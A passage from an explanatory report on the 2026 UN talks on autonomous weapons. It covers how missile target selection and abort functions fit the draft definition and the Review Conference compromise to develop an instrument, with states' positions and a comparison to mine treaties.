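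If planners have approved a quarry as the crash point, a missile that diverts there stays within its authorised parameters. Diversion to a car park that the missile selects itself is harder to defend, because nobody approved that point of impact. Planners could answer that they had authorised a rule for choosing, such as "the emptiest ground within reach". The drafters would do well to clarify whether such a rule counts as a parameter or leaves the choice to the machine.

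In the same transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, helps to clarify which missiles the text would cover. Under his distinction, a weapon is autonomous if it picks its targets from a category, but not if the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the target, such as a particular enemy formation. A missile fired at one chosen headquarters therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

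But in den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. Brimstone can search for its own targets, so it might count as an autonomous weapon even on a mission where an operator marks the target with a laser. Whether the rules cover a missile's abort function could therefore depend on whether the missile has a search mode, even if nobody has switched it on.

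### The decision of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do with it. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. The UN General Assembly had already asked the parties, in resolution 80/57, to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

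Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted five years to discuss non-binding guidelines, and Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its form, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that could win consensus or broad support, but neither asked for a treaty.

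The conference reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

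Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

The history of mines suggests that the military powers might accept a text that lets states choose between an operator and a mechanism. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined the 1996 protocol, which has self-destruction rules, but stayed out of the 1997 ban. A text offering that choice would restrict them less than the ICRC's rule, and the CCW's practice is to decide by consensus, so each of them can block anything stricter.
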